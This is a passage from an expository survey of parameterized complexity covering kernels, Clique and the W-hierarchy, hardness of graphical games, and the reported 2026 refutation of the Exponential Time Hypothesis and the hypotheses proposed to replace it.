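One way around these limits is to ask about many small instances instead of one. *Turing Kernelization for Finding Long Paths and Cycles in Restricted Graph Classes* (2014) defines a Turing kernelization as a polynomial-time algorithm that can query an oracle about any instance whose size is at most some function of k. For example, the k-Leaf Out-Tree problem is to decide whether a directed graph contains a tree with at least k leaves whose edges all point away from the root. The problem has no polynomial kernel under the usual assumption, but it has a kernel of size O(k³) once the root is fixed. An algorithm can therefore try each of the n vertices as the root and query the oracle about n small instances. This suits a checker who can handle only small questions but has time for many. The total communication is still large, and Dell and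 van Melkebeek showed that the number of questions probably cannot be reduced to n^(1−ε).

For k-Path, polynomial Turing kernels exist on planar graphs, which can be drawn without crossing edges, and on some wider families. *Turing Kernelization for Finding Long Paths in Graph Classes* (2017) extended them to every family that excludes some fixed graph as a topological minor, meaning that no graph in the family contains a copy of the fixed graph with its edges replaced by paths. The paper also explains that going much further is difficult because a polynomial Turing kernel for the somewhat broader families of bounded expansion would give one for all graphs, and whether one exists for all graphs was still an open question at the time.

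The other way around this obstacle is to accept an approximate answer. A lossy kernel is a small instance together with a method for turning its solutions into solutions of the original, losing at most a fixed factor in quality. If the factor is 1.1, for example, an optimal solution to the small instance gives a solution to the original within 10 percent of the best. This helps with Connected Vertex Cover, in which the chosen vertices must also form a connected piece of the graph. It has no exact polynomial kernel under the usual assumption, but it has a lossy one of polynomial size for every fixed factor above 1. Finding a longest path is harder to approximate, and under the same assumption it has no polynomial lossy kernel for any constant factor.

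## Clique: a problem that a small parameter does not make easy

The Clique problem is to decide whether a graph contains k vertices that all have edges to one another. Like Vertex Cover and k-Path, it involves choosing k vertices out of n. Those two problems are FPT with k as the parameter, but researchers have not found an FPT algorithm for Clique in more than thirty years of work. They use Clique as the standard for judging whether other parameterized problems are hard.

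Checking a claimed clique is trivial. For k = 10, it means looking up 45 pairs of vertices, however large the graph is. The hard part is finding a clique or proving that none exists.

### Trying every group of k vertices

A graph with 1,000 vertices contains about 2.6 × 10^23 groups of ten vertices. Testing them all at a billion groups a second would take more than eight million years. The search tree for Vertex Cover avoids such a search because an uncovered edge narrows the next choice to two vertices. Nothing in Clique narrows the choice similarly, since the first member could be any of the n vertices.

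The best-known improvement reduces finding a large clique to finding a triangle. If k = 9, an algorithm can list all cliques of three vertices and treat each as a vertex of a new graph. It joins two of them if their six members together form a clique. A triangle in the new graph is a clique of nine in the old one. Matrix multiplication can find triangles in about N^ω steps for a graph with N vertices, where ω is at least 2 and below 2.372. The new graph has up to n^(k/3) vertices, so the running time is about n^(ωk/3), or n^(0.79k).

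This lowers the exponent but leaves k in it. For n = 1,000 and k = 9, the new graph can have 166 million vertices. Reading its matrix at a billion entries a second would take about 320 days, even if ω were 2. Abboud, Fischer and Shechter (2024), in *Faster Combinatorial k-Clique Algorithms*, still gave n^(ωk/3) as the fastest running time known. A faster algorithm appeared in 2026, but Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) note in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that on graphs made of k groups of k vertices it improves only the constant in the exponent.

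Without matrix multiplication, progress has been much smaller. *Lower Bounds for Conjunctive Query Evaluation* (2025) observes that every algorithm that beats exhaustive search by a fixed power of n relies on matrix multiplication. The other methods save only powers of log n, and Abboud and colleagues saved two more factors of log n.

### Reductions that keep the parameter small

Nobody can prove outright that Clique has no FPT algorithm without also proving that P differs from NP, because if P = NP, Clique is solvable in polynomial time. Researchers therefore compare problems with one another, as they do in the theory of NP-completeness. The tool for this is a parameterized reduction, which Marx (2021) defines in the lecture *Complexity of parameterized problems*. A parameterized reduction from problem A to problem B translates each instance of A, with parameter k, into an instance of B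 with parameter k′ such that:

- the two instances have the same yes-or-no answer;
- the translation takes time f(k)·n^c;
- k′ is at most g(k), for some function g that does not involve n.

Given such a reduction, an FPT algorithm for B yields one for A. Suppose the algorithm for B takes time h(k′)·m^d on an instance of size m. The translation takes at most f(k)·n^c steps, so the instance it produces has at most that size. Solving that instance takes at most h(g(k))·(f(k)·n^c)^d steps, which is a function of k multiplied by n^(cd), so the resulting algorithm for A is FPT.

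The textbook reduction from Clique to Vertex Cover meets the first two conditions but not the third. Swapping edges and non-edges turns a clique of size k into an independent set, a set of k vertices with no edges among them. This step is a valid parameterized reduction because k stays the same. But the vertex cover consists of all the other vertices, so the parameter for Vertex Cover is n − k.

The new parameter n − k grows with the graph. To find a clique of ten among 1,000 vertices this way, we would have to find a vertex cover of size 990. The 2^k search tree could have about 10^298 branches, and even the fastest Vertex Cover algorithm has a bound of about 10^97, far more than the 2.6 × 10^23 groups we started with. The small kernel doesn't help either, because it is only guaranteed to have at most 1,980 vertices, and the graph already has just 1,000. Clique and Vertex Cover can be converted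 into each other in polynomial time, yet Vertex Cover is FPT and Clique apparently is not.

### From Clique to Multicoloured Clique

In the Multicoloured Clique problem, each vertex has one of k colours, and the question is whether there is a clique with exactly one vertex of each colour. Marx gives a short reduction from Clique to this problem.

For each vertex v of the original graph, the reduction makes k copies, v₁ to v_k, and gives copy i the colour i. If u and v are adjacent in the original graph, the reduction joins every copy of u to every copy of v. It never joins two copies of the same vertex.

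Suppose the original graph has a clique of size k. We number its vertices from 1 to k and take copy 1 of the first, copy 2 of the second, and so on. These copies all have different colours, and each pair is joined by an edge because the original vertices were. Conversely, suppose the new graph has a multicoloured clique of size k. Its vertices are all joined to one another, so no two can be copies of the same vertex. They therefore come from k different vertices, which form a clique in the original graph.

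For example, take the path A–B–C with k = 3, which contains no triangle. The new graph has nine vertices. A₁ and B₂ are adjacent, and the only vertices of the third colour are A₃, B₃ and C₃. A₃ is not adjacent to A₁, B₃ is not adjacent to B₂, and C₃ is not adjacent to A₁, so no triangle contains both A₁ and B₂. If we add the edge A–C to the original graph, then A₁, B₂ and C₃ form a triangle.

The new graph has k·n vertices and at most k² times as many edges as the original, so building it takes polynomial time. The parameter is still k, and all three conditions hold. The reverse reduction is simpler. It deletes every edge between vertices of the same colour, so any remaining clique of size k must contain exactly one vertex of each colour.

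Multicoloured Clique is often a better starting point for further reductions because it splits the search into k separate choices, one per colour. The same copying trick leads to Multicoloured Independent Set, and from there to Dominating Set, which asks for k vertices such that every other vertex is a neighbour of at least one of them. This reduction joins all the vertices of each colour to one another and adds two new vertices per colour, each adjacent to all vertices of that colour and no others. With only k choices, a solution must pick exactly one vertex of each colour, because picking one of the two new vertices instead would leave the other without a chosen neighbour.

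For every edge between vertices u and v of different colours, the reduction adds a new vertex joined to all the vertices of those two colours except u and v. The new vertex has no chosen neighbour exactly when u and v are both chosen, so a solution cannot contain both ends of any original edge.

### W[1] and the classes above it

W[1] is the class of problems that have a parameterized reduction to Clique. A problem is W[1]-hard if Clique has a parameterized reduction to it, and W[1]-complete if it is also in W[1]. An FPT algorithm for any W[1]-hard problem would give one for every problem in W[1].

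Dominating Set is W[1]-hard, but it probably can't be reduced to Clique. In NP-completeness, by contrast, most of the hard problems people study reduce to one another. To classify the harder problems, Downey and Fellows used Boolean circuits, which combine true-or-false inputs through AND, OR and NOT gates into a single output. Each input stands for a vertex and is true if we choose that vertex. The question is whether some choice of exactly k true inputs makes the output true.

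The circuit for Independent Set has a small gate for each edge, which tests that we have not chosen both ends, and one large AND gate that combines the results. The circuit for Dominating Set has a gate for each vertex, which tests whether we have chosen it or any of its neighbours. These gates can have many inputs, and a large AND gate again combines the results. The weft of a circuit is the largest number of gates with more than two inputs on any path from an input to the output. It is 1 for Independent Set and 2 for Dominating Set.

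W[t] is the class of problems with a parameterized reduction to circuits of weft t and constant depth, where depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Clique and Independent Set are complete for W[1], and Dominating Set is complete for W[2]. Hitting Set, a problem in the 2025 PACE challenge, is also complete for W[2] when the sets can be of any size. If every set has at most a fixed number d of elements, Hitting Set is FPT, because branching on the elements of one unhit set at a time gives at most d^k branches.

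W[P] is at the top of the hierarchy and allows any circuit. The levels correspond roughly to how much work it takes to check the k choices. For a clique, a checker looks only at pairs of chosen vertices. For a dominating set, it must also look at every vertex that was left out. For a problem in W[P], it may have to run an arbitrary polynomial-time computation.

A program can solve any problem in W[P] by trying all of the roughly n^k ways to choose k inputs, or n^g(k) if a reduction has changed the parameter. So the classes are nested:

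FPT ⊆ W[1] ⊆ W[2] ⊆ … ⊆ W[P] ⊆ XP.

Only the two ends of this chain are known to differ. Consider the problem of whether a given program accepts its input within n^k steps. We can solve it by running the program for that many steps, so the problem is in XP. If it were FPT, some algorithm would solve it in time f(k)·n^c for some constant c. Anything that a program can decide in n^k steps, for any fixed k, would then take only about n^c steps. But the time hierarchy theorem shows that some problems can be decided in n^(c+2) steps but not in about n^c.

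W[P] must therefore differ from FPT or from XP, but nobody has proved which. Researchers conjecture that FPT differs from W[1] and that each level of the hierarchy is larger than the one below. According to course notes from EPFL (2021), the second conjecture does not follow from P ≠ NP.

### Grounds for the conjecture

The simplest reason to believe that FPT ≠ W[1] is that nobody has found an FPT algorithm for Clique, despite a long search. Researchers have identified hundreds of other W[1]-hard problems since the 1990s, and an FPT algorithm for any of them would give one for Clique. People working on those problems have therefore been testing the conjecture, often without intending to. This argument has been weaker since October 2026, because the Exponential Time Hypothesis turned out to be false after 27 years of similar support.

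Another reason to believe Clique is hard comes from Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Clique is equivalent, under parameterized reductions, to asking whether a machine that can branch in many directions at every step has some run that halts within k steps. A general-purpose machine seems to have no structure that an algorithm could exploit, so it's hard to see how one could avoid trying the runs. Marx calls the assumption about Clique the "Engineers' Hypothesis" and the one about machines the "Theorists' Hypothesis", and regards the link between them as some supporting evidence, mainly of theoretical interest. The same intuition leads people to believe P ≠ NP, since nobody knows an efficient way to replace lucky guesses with ordinary computation.

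The Exponential Time Hypothesis implies the conjecture and used to be a third reason to believe it. The refutation of the hypothesis removed that reason but did not refute the conjecture. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (Molter, 2026) explains how far the consequences extend. W[1] contains a class called M[1], whose typical problem is a 3-SAT formula with only about k·log n variables in an input padded to length n. A subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT solves such formulas in FPT time, so M[1] is now known to be no larger than FPT.

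The new algorithms for 3-SAT do not help with Clique by the obvious route, because the translated formula is too large. Choosing ten vertices out of 1,000 takes only 100 true-or-false variables, ten for each chosen vertex. But the formula must also rule out every pair of vertices without an edge, for each of the 45 pairs of positions among the ten. That can take 45 million clauses of 20 literals each, and splitting them into clauses of three literals adds hundreds of millions of variables. A cleverer translation might exist.

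If the conjecture is true, W[1]-hardness rules out running times of the form f(k)·n^c. But Pilipczuk (2017), in the lecture *ETH and SETH lower bounds*, remarks that FPT ≠ W[1] seems too weak to distinguish an exponent of k from one of log k. For n = 1,000 and k = 10, an algorithm for Clique that took n^(log₂ k) steps would need about 10^10 steps, which would take ten seconds instead of eight million years. The result that excluded such an algorithm assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and now depends on a separate conjecture about finding cliques in graphs made of k groups of k vertices.

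### Why FPT ≠ W[1] should be harder to prove than P ≠ NP

A proof that FPT ≠ W[1] would also prove that P ≠ NP, but nobody knows whether the converse holds. *On W[1]-Hardness as Evidence for Intractability* (Bottesch, 2018) collects reasons to think that FPT ≠ W[1] is a considerably stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP.

The most informative of these is a theorem of Cai, Chen, Downey and Fellows about short certificates. A checker doesn't need to be given a certificate of only about log n bits, because there are only polynomially many strings of that length and it can try them all. NP allows certificates of any polynomial length, and P ≠ NP means that some problems in NP can't be solved in polynomial time without one. By the theorem, FPT ≠ W[P] is true exactly when certificates are needed even at lengths barely above log n. This means that for every function h(n) that is easy to compute and grows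 without limit, however slowly, certificates of about h(n)·log n bits let a polynomial-time checker solve some problems that it could not solve alone.

One such h is the number of times we must take the logarithm of n to reach 1, which is at most 5 for every n up to 2^65,536. No choice of h is the slowest, because the logarithm of any such function grows even more slowly. Proving FPT ≠ W[P] would require proving every one of these infinitely many separations. Proving FPT ≠ W[1] is at least as hard, because W[1] is contained in W[P].

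Certificates of this length are a natural model of pointers to k places in the input. Naming ten lines in a program of 10,000 lines takes about 140 bits, or ten times log n. If FPT = W[P], a checker could do without such pointers and still run in time f(k) times a polynomial in the length of the program. If the classes differ, there are problems that a checker can solve in FPT time when a generator points to the right k places, but that no FPT algorithm can solve without those pointers.

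Bottesch gives evidence that proving the separation for a single slow-growing h would not be enough to derive the rest. The evidence uses oracles, which are imaginary devices that answer certain questions in one step. For every h, there is an oracle with which certificates of length h(n)·log n are indispensable and yet FPT = W[P]. An argument that works with any oracle therefore cannot derive FPT ≠ W[P] from the separation for one h. Bottesch concedes that this is a weak barrier, since complexity theorists have repeatedly found proofs that do not carry over to oracles.

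Bottesch also found a structural difference between the two conjectures. An NP machine gains nothing from an oracle for problems in P, because it can do those computations itself. The machines that define W[1] compute for a long time without guessing, then guess during a final phase whose length depends only on k. That phase is too short for them to run a large circuit on what they guessed. An oracle for FPT problems can run the circuit for them, which raises their power to W[P]. So either W[1] = W[P], which would collapse the hierarchy, or FPT takes up more of W[1] than P does of NP.

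W[1]-hardness is good evidence that a problem has no FPT algorithm, but it is weaker evidence of difficulty than NP-hardness. It relies on the conjecture that FPT ≠ W[1], which claims more than P ≠ NP and so could be false even if P ≠ NP is true. In that case, Clique would have an FPT algorithm.

### Equilibria in games on tree-like graphs

Clique becomes FPT if k is the largest number of neighbours any vertex has, instead of the solution size. But structural parameters like this one can also fail to make a problem easy. In a graphical game, for example, the players are the vertices of a graph, and each player's payoff depends only on their own strategy and those of their neighbours. A pure Nash equilibrium is a choice of one strategy for each player such that nobody can gain by switching alone. Deciding whether a graphical game has one is NP-complete, even if every player has two strategies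 and at most three neighbours.

Treewidth looks like a promising parameter, because a game on a tree-like graph splits into parts that interact through only a few players. If each player has α strategies and at most Δ neighbours, the standard algorithm takes about α^((Δ+1)·tw) steps on a graph of treewidth tw, up to a polynomial factor. In 2015 Thomas and van Leeuwen published an algorithm that appeared to remove Δ from the exponent, leaving α^O(tw). With two strategies per player, that running time would make the problem FPT by treewidth.

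Lampis and Lu (2026) report in *Pure Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games of Bounded Width Revisited* that the algorithm is seriously flawed, although other researchers had apparently accepted it as the best available. They also prove that no corrected version can achieve the claimed running time unless FPT = W[1], because the problem is W[1]-hard when parameterized by treewidth, even with two strategies.

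Their proof turns Multicoloured Clique into a game. Suppose there are k = 10 colours and 1,024 vertices of each. For each colour, the game has ten players whose strategies, 0 or 1, spell out the number of a vertex in binary. These players receive the same payoff whatever they do, so they never gain by switching. For each pair of colours, a checking player does best by playing 1 if an edge joins the two vertices spelled out by those colours' twenty players, and 0 otherwise. Each checking player is linked to two further players. If it plays 1, neither of them gains by switching. If it plays 0, one does better by matching the other's strategy and the other does better by differing, so one of them always gains by switching. The game therefore has an equilibrium exactly when the original graph has a multicoloured clique.

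This game has 100 players who spell out vertices and another 135, three for each of the 45 pairs of colours. Every edge of the game's graph touches at least one of those 135 players, so they form a vertex cover, and treewidth is never larger than the vertex cover number. With a million vertices per colour instead of 1,024, the number of spelling players would double, but there would still be 135 others. The reduction keeps the parameter below 3k², so the problem is W[1]-hard even when parameterized by vertex cover number. The game's graph has a simple structure because the reduction has moved the original graph's edges into the checking players' payoff tables, whose contents treewidth does not measure. Each of these tables can have about eight million entries.

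The problem is still in XP because of the same tables. If each player has α strategies, a player with Δ neighbours needs a table of α^(Δ+1) entries, so the input is at least that long. The standard algorithm takes α^((Δ+1)·tw) steps, so its running time is at most the input length raised to the power tw.

For two strategies, treewidth and the number of neighbours together make the problem FPT, but neither is enough alone. Lampis and Lu also improved the algorithm for this combination, reducing a factor in the exponent from Δ + 1 to 2Δ/3 + 1, rounded down, where Δ is the maximum number of neighbours. With three neighbours and treewidth 10, the main term falls from 2^40 to 2^30. At a billion steps a second, that is a drop from about eighteen minutes to about one second.

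## 3-SAT: the refuted Exponential Time Hypothesis and the assumptions that remain

A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins at most three literals with "or". A literal is a variable or its negation. An assignment makes every variable true or false, and it satisfies the formula if every clause contains at least one true literal. The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether a satisfying assignment exists. It is NP-complete, and from 1999 to 2026 researchers also used it to estimate how much time other hard problems need.

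Trying every assignment of n variables takes about 2^n steps, but branching is faster. An algorithm can take a clause with three literals and try three cases: the first literal is true, the first is false and the second true, or only the third is true. These cases fix one, two and three variables, so the number of branches f(n) is at most f(n−1) + f(n−2) + f(n−3), which grows as about 1.84^n. Monien and Speckenmeyer published a refined version in 1985. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) gives its base as the golden ratio, about 1.618. For 100 variables, that means about 8 × 10^20 branches, compared with about 10^30 assignments.

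Later algorithms lowered the base further but did not bring it arbitrarily close to 1. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that no algorithms could. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is that for some constant c > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(cn), up to polynomial factors. This is a much stronger claim than P ≠ NP, which would allow a 2^√n-time algorithm.

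### How a reduction carries a lower bound

ETH implied that no algorithm solves Vertex Cover in time 2^o(k)·n^O(1) or Clique in time f(k)·n^o(k), where o(k) stands for any function that grows more slowly than k, such as √k or k/log k. Under ETH, researchers could lower the base of 1.2528^k for Vertex Cover but could never replace the exponent k with a function that grows more slowly. For Clique, trying every group of k vertices was optimal up to a constant factor in the exponent.

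The bound for Vertex Cover comes from a textbook reduction. For each variable x, we draw an edge between two vertices labelled "x" and "not x". For each clause, we draw a triangle whose corners stand for its three literals, and join each corner to the vertex with the same label. Any cover needs at least one end of every variable edge and two corners of every triangle, so with n variables and m clauses it has at least n + 2m vertices.

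A cover of exactly that size leaves out one corner of each triangle. To cover the edge from that corner to its label, it must contain the label. If we make the labels in the cover true, every clause has a true literal. Conversely, any satisfying assignment gives a cover of size n + 2m. A formula with 50 variables and 200 clauses therefore becomes a Vertex Cover instance with k = 450.

A 2^o(k) algorithm for Vertex Cover would then solve 3-SAT in time 2^o(n+m). That doesn't yet contradict ETH, because a formula can have around n³ clauses. The sparsification lemma of Impagliazzo, Paturi and Francis Zane reduces the number of clauses. For any ε > 0, it splits a formula into at most 2^(εn) formulas, each with at most C·n clauses, where C depends only on ε. The original formula is satisfiable exactly when at least one of these is. Solving them one by one would take 2^(εn)·2^o(n) steps, and since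 ε can be as small as we like, ETH would be false.

For Clique, starting from 3-colouring is easier, because a 3-SAT formula translates into a 3-colouring problem on a graph whose number of vertices is proportional to n + m. Suppose that graph has 60 vertices. We split them into six groups of ten and make a new vertex for each valid colouring of each group, which gives at most 3^10 = 59,049 new vertices per group. We join two new vertices from different groups if their colourings are compatible. A clique of six in the new graph then corresponds to a valid 3-colouring of the whole original graph.

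In general, N vertices in k groups give at most k·3^(N/k) new vertices. If an algorithm could find cliques with an exponent of √k instead of k, it would solve the colouring problem in about 3^(N/√k) steps. If k grew with N, slowly enough to keep f(k) small, this running time would be subexponential.

### The refutation of October 2026

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted ETH. For every fixed clause length k, the model's algorithm counts the satisfying assignments of a k-SAT formula in time 2^O(n log log n/√log n), up to a polynomial factor. The exponent grows more slowly than n, so it eventually falls below cn for every c > 0. OpenAI also published a proof of a slightly weaker but still subexponential bound in Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. People still have to check that the formal statement means what it should, and Szeider did this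 in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* and found the statement correct.

Anthropic had independently found an algorithm. According to its paper *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (27 October 2026), an internal Claude research model discovered the core of the algorithm on 16 October, with 14 million output tokens and no human input. The algorithm also counts satisfying assignments, and it too has a Lean proof.

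Simpler proofs followed within days. Lance Fortnow's blog post that week, *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), recommends starting with an exposition by Ryan O'Donnell, who aimed for simplicity instead of the best bound. Shiva Kintali's version gives a separate algorithm for each ε > 0, with running time 2^(εn) times a polynomial that depends on ε. This is enough to refute ETH, which claims that one fixed c holds for every algorithm. In November, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page proof that they call "elementary and self-contained", as quoted in Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

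### Counting solutions by interpolation

The main text of OpenAI's paper and Kintali's simplification both use interpolation, which reconstructs a curve from a few of its points. Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain the idea with two clauses, (x₁ or x₂) and (x₂ or x₃). We write 1 for true and 0 for false, and score each clause 1 if an assignment satisfies it and 0 otherwise. The product of the two scores is 1 only when both clauses hold, so adding up the products over all eight assignments gives the number of satisfying assignments, which is five.

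If the clauses had no variable in common, we could count the satisfying assignments for each clause separately and multiply the counts. For 100 variables in two unconnected groups of 50, this takes 2 × 2^50 steps instead of 2^100. Here both clauses contain x₂. To weaken this dependence, the algorithm replaces x₂ in the second clause with (1 − T)·x₂ + T·x₃, where T is an adjustable number. The score of a clause (a or b) is a + b − ab, which also works for fractions. The product of the two clause scores, summed over all eight assignments, is 5 − 2T.

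At T = 0 the blend equals x₂, so the total is the count we want. At T = 1 the second clause becomes (x₃ or x₃) and no longer involves x₂. Three of the four assignments of x₁ and x₂ satisfy the first clause, and one of the two values of x₃ satisfies the second, so the total is 3 × 1 = 3.

The algorithm also needs the slope at T = 1, because one point does not determine a line. The second clause's score changes at the rate −x₂·(1 − x₃), so we can again treat the groups separately. Two assignments of x₁ and x₂ satisfy the first clause with x₂ = 1, and one value of x₃ makes 1 − x₃ equal to 1. The slope is therefore −2 × 1 = −2. Moving back from T = 1 to T = 0 gives a count of 3 + 2 = 5, which the algorithm finds without searching all three variables together.

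In larger formulas, the clauses usually connect the variables so closely that no single value of T separates them into groups. The algorithm therefore lets clauses depend on other groups through summaries, such as how many of a group's variables are true. Once the value of every summary is fixed, the groups are independent. The algorithm tries every combination of values, so three summaries with 11 possible values each would take 1,331 rounds. The curve also has a high degree, so the algorithm needs several values of T, and at each one it needs the slope, the slope's rate of change and so on. To limit the degree, it first applies sparsification and replaces variables with linked copies until each variable occurs in at most three clauses.

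Smaller groups are quicker to search but require more summaries, and using fewer values of T requires more rates of change. OpenAI's construction balances these trade-offs so that each part of the work grows as 2 to the power of a shrinking fraction of n. The saving is so small because the construction uses only about √log n/(log log n)² groups. A different method in an appendix, which combines tables of numbers along a network, removes one factor of log log n from the exponent.

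According to *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (Fischer, 2026), Anthropic's algorithm rewrites the count as a sum of positive and negative terms, chooses an efficient order of evaluation for each term, and then repeats the process on the results.

### How large a formula has to be

If we ignore the hidden constant and use logarithms to base 2, OpenAI's exponent is below n only for more than 2^16 = 65,536 variables. The saving then grows slowly. The algorithm overtakes the golden-ratio algorithm of 1985 at about 2^86 variables, and its exponent falls to n/2 only at n = 2^256, which is about 10^77.

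These numbers grow rapidly with the constant. Dias and Lima, using natural logarithms, calculate that a constant of 2 would move the starting point to about 10^32 variables, a constant of 3 to 10^126 and a constant of 10 to 10^3,517. Szeider found from the parameters in OpenAI's paper that the algorithm tries every assignment if the formula has fewer than 2^131,071 (about 10^39,456) variables and clauses. The news report *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) puts the threshold for Anthropic's algorithm above 10^10,000 variables, which corresponds to a log₂ n of about 33,000 instead of 16.

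Even the first number for OpenAI's algorithm understates the problem, because an algorithm can stop using exhaustive search long before it becomes faster than it. Dias and Lima show that for formulas with a bounded number of clauses per variable, the running time guaranteed by OpenAI's proof stays above 2^n until log₂(n + m) exceeds a billion, and no computer could store a formula that large. The refutation changes what researchers can prove about growth rates, but it does not make any actual formula easier to solve.

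### Vertex Cover and M[1]

ETH implied that Vertex Cover could not be solved in time 2^o(k) plus a polynomial in the input size, and that bound is now false. Vertex Cover has a kernel with at most 2k vertices, which we can describe by a formula with one variable per vertex and a two-literal clause for each edge. A circuit that counts the chosen vertices and compares the total with k adds only O(k) variables and uses clauses of bounded length. The new algorithm solves this formula in time 2^o(k), and computing the kernel takes polynomial time. Earlier algorithms, whose running times grow with k roughly as 1.25^k, are still the fastest for any k that could occur in practice.

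The refutation also makes M[1] equal to FPT. M[1] is the class of problems that reduce to 3-SAT on formulas with k·log₂ n variables in an input padded to length n. Trying all assignments takes n^k steps. An algorithm that divides the exponent by at least k needs at most n steps. OpenAI's algorithm does this for every formula above a size that depends only on k. Below that size, exhaustive search takes time bounded by a function of k. This version of 3-SAT is therefore in FPT.

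The function of k is so large that this is an unusually clear example of a useless FPT algorithm. For k = 10, even without the hidden constant, the algorithm reduces the exponent tenfold only for formulas with more than about 2^20,500 variables. The bound f(10) from this argument is 2 raised to that number.

Before October 2026, researchers asked whether M[1] = W[1]. The new algorithms show that M[1] = FPT, so the question is now whether FPT = W[1], which remains open. If the two classes are equal, Clique is FPT.

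### Lower bounds without ETH

Unlike the bound for Vertex Cover, the bound for Clique may still be true. The refutation removed the argument that Clique has no f(k)·n^o(k) algorithm, but it did not supply such an algorithm. In general, a bound that followed from ETH has lost that support but is not necessarily false. The same applies to bounds that relied on the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which the base of the running time for k-SAT gets arbitrarily close to 2 as k grows. That hypothesis implies ETH, so it is also false.

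Many NP-complete problems are unaffected because the known reductions to 3-SAT use so many extra variables that the new algorithms give no improvement. Fortnow's post on Computational Complexity gives the examples of Subset Sum and the travelling salesman problem, whose best algorithms still take about 2^(n/2) and 2^n steps. There is, however, a small gain for guessing and checking in general. Bernardo Subercaseaux observed that if a multitape Turing machine guesses an answer and checks it within T steps, an ordinary machine can do the same job in 2^O(T(log log T)³/√log T) steps, whereas trying all guesses can take 2^O(T).

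### The Satisfiability Hypothesis

Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt had proposed the weaker Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH) in 1990. Under SH, for every ε > 0, no algorithm running in time O(2^(L^(1−ε))) decides whether a CNF formula of length L, with clauses of any length, is satisfiable. An algorithm with an exponent of n/log n would be enough to refute ETH, but refuting SH would take an exponent such as L^0.99.

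For n = 2^1,000, an exponent of n^0.99 would be smaller than n by a factor of 1,024, while OpenAI's exponent, ignoring its constant, is smaller by a factor of only about three.

Brunner and colleagues prove that SH is equivalent to Weak ETH, a newer hypothesis that no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in time O(2^(n^(1−ε))). One direction uses a standard encoding of any CNF formula of length L as a 3-SAT formula whose number of variables is proportional to L. In the other direction, ordinary sparsification creates too many formulas, because 2^(εn) already exceeds the time limit, so Brunner and colleagues let ε shrink as n grows. This gives at most 2^O(n^(1−δ)) formulas with about n^(1+Cδ) clauses each, where C is a constant and we can choose δ. For example, if an algorithm solved CNF formulas in time 2^(L^0.9) and C were 5, choosing δ = 0.01 would give an exponent of about n^0.945 for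 each formula, which is still smaller than n by a fixed power of n.

Existing reductions from 3-SAT then also work with SH. If a reduction turns a formula with s variables and clauses into an instance with parameter k at most s^b, SH excludes running times of 2^O(k^(1/b−ε)), up to a polynomial factor. The reduction to Vertex Cover has b = 1, so SH excludes 2^(k^0.99), whereas ETH excluded 2^o(k). On planar graphs the reduction has b = 2, so SH excludes 2^(k^0.49), whereas ETH excluded 2^o(√k). Brunner and colleagues contrast this small loss with a *WIRED* headline that called decades of computer science research "irrelevant".

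SH loses more where logarithmic factors matter, because it cannot distinguish exponents of k, k/log k and k·log k. The argument with groups of colourings also does not recover the bound for Clique from SH. Because f may be any computable function, k may have to grow extremely slowly with N. Replacing k by √k in the exponent then saves only a factor that grows without limit but more slowly than any fixed power of N.

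Li's more precise hypothesis is that, for a chosen constant c, solving CNF formulas of length L takes more than 2^(L/(log L)^c) steps. The new algorithms refute it for c below ½ and leave it open for larger c. A bound based on it could therefore lose its basis if the next improvement to the algorithms refutes the hypothesis for the chosen c.

We have no strong reason to think that SH is safe from better versions of the same methods. Dias and Lima prove that the simplest form of interpolation needs at least 2^(c√n) steps on random 3-SAT formulas, under a cost model that matches OpenAI's procedure. For example, the weight of x₂ in the blend is a polynomial in T that equals 1 at T = 0, so it can be zero at only a few other points, which limits how many links the algorithm can cut. But an algorithm that came anywhere near 2^√n steps would still refute SH, and the lower bound does not apply to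 the network method.

### The k×k Clique Hypothesis

Stefan Szeider proposed a different replacement that keeps the logarithmic factors. In the k×k Clique problem, the vertices form a grid with k rows of k vertices, and we want a clique with one vertex from every row. There are k^k = 2^(k·log₂ k) ways to choose one vertex from each row. ETH implied that no algorithm solves the problem in 2^o(k log k) steps, and Szeider's k×k Clique Hypothesis is that this remains true.

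SH gives a much weaker bound for the problem. It excludes algorithms with 2^(k^0.99) steps but would allow one with 2^k. For k = 100, that is about 10^30 steps rather than 10^200.

No known argument uses the new 3-SAT algorithms to refute Szeider's hypothesis. The obvious ways of writing the problem as a formula need either clauses that lengthen with k or too many variables. Molter reports that applying OpenAI's network method directly gives a faster algorithm only when very few pairs of rows, o(k·√log k) out of about k²/2, contain two vertices without an edge between them.

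The hypothesis recovers the full bound for Clique. The reduction splits the s rows of a grid into k blocks and makes a new vertex for each of the s^(s/k) ways to choose one vertex from every row of a block. It joins compatible choices from different blocks, so a clique of k new vertices corresponds to a clique across all s rows. An algorithm for Clique with exponent √k would then solve the grid problem in about s^(s/√k) steps. The hypothesis rules this out, along with any f(k)·n^o(k) algorithm for computable f, so it implies FPT ≠ W[1]. It also recovers other bounds with logarithmic factors in the exponent, including one for packing disjoint cycles into a graph that resembles a path.

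The drawback of this precision is that Szeider's hypothesis assumes the hardness of k×k Clique, which could previously be proved from ETH. That hypothesis has a much shorter history as an independent conjecture than SH or FPT ≠ W[1].

### Running times from FPT ≠ W[1]

Molter asks how many of the old bounds follow from FPT ≠ W[1] alone, even though that conjecture does not involve subexponential time. The approach uses reductions in which the new parameter may grow at most logarithmically with n.

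Suppose a reduction turns a Clique instance with n vertices into an instance of another problem with parameter p at most g(k)·log₂ n. Suppose also that an algorithm solves the other problem in time 2^h(p), up to a polynomial factor, where h(p) grows more slowly than p. For every number j there is then a cutoff T(j) beyond which h(p) is at most p/j. We choose j = g(k) and consider two cases:

- If p is at least T(g(k)), then h(p) is at most p/g(k), which is at most log₂ n. The factor 2^h(p) is therefore at most n.
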